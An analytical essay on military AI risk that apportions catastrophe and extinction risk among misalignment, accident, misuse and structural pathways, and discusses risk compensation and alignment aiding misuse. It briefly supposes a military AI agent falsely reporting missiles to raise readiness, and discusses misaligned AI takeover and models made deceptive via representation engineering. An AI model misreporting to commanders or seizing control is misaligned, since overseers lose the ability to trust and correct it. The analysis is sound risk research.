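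The ranking of risks also depends on the question asked. When the Delphi experts named the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Overreliance on AI, which is close to automation bias because it includes trusting AI too much in critical situations, ranked eighth out of 24 on this question but 20th by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought more readily of familiar risks, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about.

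Estimates of catastrophe risk, unlike most forecasts, can barely be tested by waiting to see what happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and another gives 5%. If none happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 99 to 95, so someone who began with equal trust in both would end up about 51% in favour of the first. If a catastrophe did happen, few people would be in a position to compare the forecasts.

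The accuracy of the tournament's short-term forecasts is indirect evidence of how far to trust its long-term ones. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the predictions that had come due and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to distrust very low risk estimates that assume slow progress, but faster progress does not by itself make an AI misaligned or give it control of missiles. The difference in accuracy is also too small to show which group's column in the table is more reliable. The two columns disagree about whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

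## What removing misalignment does to total risk

Expert estimates give the likelihood of each kind of catastrophe, but not how much removing one of its causes would reduce total risk. These quantities differ because one catastrophe can require two causes, such as a false alarm and missiles kept ready to launch on warning. Removing either cause would prevent that catastrophe, so it counts in full towards the share of risk attributable to each.

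### Ten units of risk

Suppose military AI creates ten equal units of global catastrophe risk, each a small probability. The table divides these units by the causes each catastrophe needs. It also divides ten much smaller units of extinction risk, assigning most of them to misalignment because RAND thought extinction would require deliberate action. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Causes needed | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
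|---|---|---|
| Accident alone | 2 | 0 |
| Accident and structural risk | 3 | 1 |
| Misuse alone | 1 | 1 |
| Misuse and structural risk | 1 | 1 |
| Structural risk alone | 1 | 0 |
| Misalignment alone | 1 | 5 |
| Misalignment and structural risk | 1 | 2 |

Removing misalignment prevents every catastrophe that needs it. For global catastrophe that is two units out of ten, or 20%. The same calculation for each pathway gives these attributable shares:

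| Pathway removed | Global catastrophe risk saved | Extinction risk saved |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | 60% | 40% |
| Accident | 50% | 10% |
| Misuse | 20% | 20% |
| Misalignment | 20% | 70% |
| Sum | 150% | 140% |

The shares of global catastrophe risk add up to 150% because five of the ten units have two causes and are counted twice. For the same reason, removing misalignment and structural risk together would prevent 70% of the risk, not 80%. Splitting each shared unit equally between its causes would give accident and structural risk 3.5 units each and the other two pathways 1.5 each, for a total of ten. This might be a fair way to divide blame, but it would mislead a government that wants to know what a policy would achieve, since removing accidents would prevent five units of risk, not 3.5.

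For extinction, misalignment rises from joint last to first, and accident falls from second place to last. Structural risk ranks near the top in both columns because it contributes to every other kind of catastrophe.

The overlap between structural risk and misalignment could be larger than the table assumes. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the danger of losing control of AI depends on how capable it is, how fast it is advancing and how much developers have learned about safety. The model assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. An agreement that slowed a race by a year could therefore prevent many of the same catastrophes as better alignment methods. However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger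 safety research removes.

Attributable shares can also add up to less than 100% when either of two causes would be enough. If misalignment and accident each had an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, the total risk would be 75%. Removing either would reduce the total to 50%, a fall of one third, so the two shares would add up to only two thirds. This hardly matters when the risks are small, but it is one reason why, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, blocking one pathway does not show how much overall risk has fallen until someone has examined the alternatives.

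### What happens when people trust the systems more

These reductions assume that the other pathways stay the same. But a government that no longer feared misalignment might let AI run the whole warning network or command more of its fleet, where it could still make ordinary mistakes. Without misalignment, eight units of global catastrophe risk remain, and five of them involve accidents. If those five rise by 40% to seven, the total returns to ten, which cancels the reduction. For extinction risk, accident risk would have to rise eightfold to do the same.

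Economists call this *risk compensation*, meaning that people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gives the classic example, Peltzman's 1975 finding that seatbelt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the protection. Rival states might have more to gain than drivers usually do from being slightly more reckless than each other.

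*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), works out when this effect would be strong enough to raise the total risk. In its model, two states race to deploy a technology. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has some chance of moving up one level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by *e*, the enmity between the states. Because *e* is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

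In one of the draft's examples, one state is one level ahead, enmity is 0.3, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The table applies the model's rules to this example and shows the safest outcome where the rules allow several.

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
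|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 8% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 9% |

Cutting the risk of each deployment from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the chance of disaster, because the states stop waiting. Cutting the risk further, to 8%, lowers the chance of disaster because the states cannot become any more reckless, but the chance remains higher than it was at 22%.

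The result requires that the states are holding back from their most powerful version before the improvement, and that the improvement is large enough to tempt them to deploy it but too small to offset the added risk. Stafford and colleagues prove the result for evenly matched states, provided that the weaker version works moderately well and is safe enough. Their calculations suggest that it also holds when one state is ahead. More enmity never makes the race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are often already deploying the riskiest version.

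A closely related model, which involved all three of the draft's authors, gives less pessimistic results. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but it treats an actual increase in risk as an edge case that depends on restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. It therefore seems more reasonable to expect risk compensation to shrink the benefit of removing misalignment than to raise total risk.

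The effect on total risk may also depend on the kind of safety improvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what that knowledge can handle. Both firms race if the danger beyond that point is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if the danger is high enough. Research that reduced this danger could therefore encourage a race. Faster growth in safety knowledge favours restraint, because firms can advance quickly while staying within the limit. The model is about profit-seeking companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

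Whether the conditions for a backfire are met depends on the military system. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon is already willing to field imperfect AI agents for battle management, so aligning those agents better would probably reduce the risk. Governments are still holding back from automating nuclear launch decisions, so a modest improvement in alignment might do harm there. Stafford and colleagues warn that ideas for making automated nuclear command more reliable may lead countries to take greater risks overall. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can cut the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker technology safe so that states choose it instead.

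### Alignment can help people who want to do harm

Removing misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider AI that is better than humans at virtually every intellectual task. A general who wanted to seize power could not rely on a misaligned system of this kind to carry out his plan. Alignment makes such a system predictable and useful to him.

They then examine how current methods might contribute. Developers train language models on human feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model is also useful to someone planning an attack. Harmlessness training counteracts this, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. In *representation engineering*, developers change a model's internal activations to make it, for example, more honest, but the same technique can make it more deceptive.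 Ordinary users usually lack the access this requires, but developers have it, as would a government that forced them to cooperate.

In the ten-unit example, misuse accounts for two units of global catastrophe risk. If obedient systems doubled the risk from misuse, the increase would cancel the reduction from removing misalignment, even with no change in accidents. For extinction, misuse would have to become four and a half times as likely to cancel the reduction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" and do not estimate how much alignment would increase misuse.

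They also argue that the tradeoff can be avoided. A developer could give the AI closed-ended goals, which are limited in time and space, or build it to follow learned rules of thumb instead of making plans. Either might reduce its interest in power without making it more useful to a tyrant, though they note that rules of thumb can also favour gaining power. A developer could instead align the AI with the interests of everyone it might affect. Researchers could also work on *robustness*, which means keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions and under attempts to manipulate it.

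Some of these methods suit armed forces better than others. A closed-ended goal can work as a military order, such as "Follow this submarine until Thursday." Alignment with everyone is hardly an option, because no armed force is likely to want a weapon that gives weight to the enemy's interests. Robustness looks the most promising, since it would make a system harder for hackers to redirect and less likely to fail in unusual weather. But a perfectly robust system with a bad goal would also be hard to redirect.

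### Narrowing a system and aligning it

After its agent made up a dozen missiles to raise readiness, Country A could retrain the agent until it reported honestly, or replace it with a set of narrow programs and have officers combine their results. Either would remove the wrong goal, but the two options would affect the other pathways differently.

An aligned agent would keep control of the whole warning picture, and A might give it more control because of its good record. With narrow programs, people would do that work, so accidents seem more likely to increase after aligning than after narrowing. But narrowing could also lead to risk compensation. A's generals might think software too simple to deceive them is safe to connect more closely to the missiles, even though it could still mistake sunlight for rocket exhaust.

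The comparison is less clear for misuse. A narrow system cannot refuse an unlawful order, while an aligned general system might. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that making a very capable AI less agentic, or less able to pursue goals on its own, lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk of misuse, because the AI can't resist being misused. However, they compare systems with the same general ability, and a less agentic system isn't necessarily narrow. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions is broad but not very agentic. Narrowness also limits how much a system can help someone plotting a coup, so narrowing seems safer than aligning unless the aligned system reliably refuses unlawful orders.

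*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes but can also make automated surveillance more complete. Reducing accidents can therefore make misuse more effective, even in narrow systems that have no goals to align.

Neither approach does much to reduce the fear of losing nuclear forces, since narrow and perfectly obedient software can still hunt for submarines. Narrowing could even add to structural risk if only one country did it. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind but close enough to have a chance cuts corners when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that human participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A country that gave up general military AI while its rival did not might therefore rush its narrow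 systems into service to compensate.

### Benefits beyond misalignment

The argument so far may undervalue efforts against misalignment, because they can also have good side effects. Robustness research applies to ordinary errors as well as wrong goals. If a programme that removed misalignment also cut accident risk by 20%, it would remove three of the ten units of risk instead of two. This benefit comes from alignment research, so a government that only bought narrower software would not automatically get it, although software with one bounded task is usually easier to test.

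Giving up general military systems might also slow the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. General AI may offer the most decisive military advantage, so rivals that agreed to forgo it would have less reason to cut corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country's decision to race towards general AI makes its rivals more likely to race too. In the example, a 20% cut in the remaining structural risk would remove another unit of risk.

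A country that is behind would need a reason to accept such an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the paper's model, such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

The main weakness in this argument is that companies would go on building general AI for civilian customers. As long as armed forces could adopt it within weeks, a promise to use only narrow AI would leave much of the military advantage of general AI within reach. Rules that bind only the user may also work badly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which weak safety rules imposed only on those who adapt a general AI to a particular use can make it less safe, while suitable standards for both them and its developer can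 make it safer. An armed force that adapts a commercial system would be one of these adapters.

### Are the largest risks left in place?

The claim that keeping military AI narrow leaves the largest risks in place is most convincing if "largest" means most probable. In the example, removing misalignment leaves 80% of the risk of global catastrophe, and accident and structural risk are each larger than misalignment. The weights are invented, but they fit what armed forces do today. False alarms, hair-trigger postures and competitive pressure already exist, while a misaligned agent would need abilities that narrow systems lack and control that governments have mostly not given to AI. If governments handed most of their battle management to general agents, the weights would have to change.

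The answer is less certain for expected deaths, which depend on the size of each catastrophe as well as its probability. Misalignment accounts for two units and everything else for eight, so misalignment causes more expected deaths if its catastrophes kill, on average, more than four times as many people as the others. If the others kill 100 million people on average, misalignment would pass that threshold if just one in 20 of its catastrophes killed all 8.2 billion people alive. But if the others kill more than about two billion on average, misalignment could not cause more expected deaths even if each of its catastrophes killed everyone. A 2022 estimate of famine deaths after a war between the United States and Russia is well above two billion, at more than five billion, while many regional wars would kill far fewer. The answer therefore depends partly on the unresolved science of nuclear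 winter.

If "largest" means most likely to cause extinction, the claim is probably false for military AI alone. In the example, removing misalignment cuts the risk by 70%, and no plausible increase in risk from the other pathways would offset that. The 70% is also an assumption, but the expert and superforecaster medians both suggest that misalignment matters more as the death toll rises.

For extinction risk from all AI, however, the claim could be true for a different reason. Suppose again that military systems account for 10% of the extinction risk from misaligned AI. Narrowing those systems would remove seven units of risk and leave 63 in civilian systems, so misalignment outside the armed forces would be the largest remaining risk. Some of that risk might involve weapons, if a misaligned civilian system broke into military networks.

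None of these three measures counts a permanent takeover that leaves most people alive, whether by a misaligned AI or by a dictator with an obedient one. Removing misalignment would prevent the AI's takeover, but doing so by making general AI more obedient could make the dictator's more likely.
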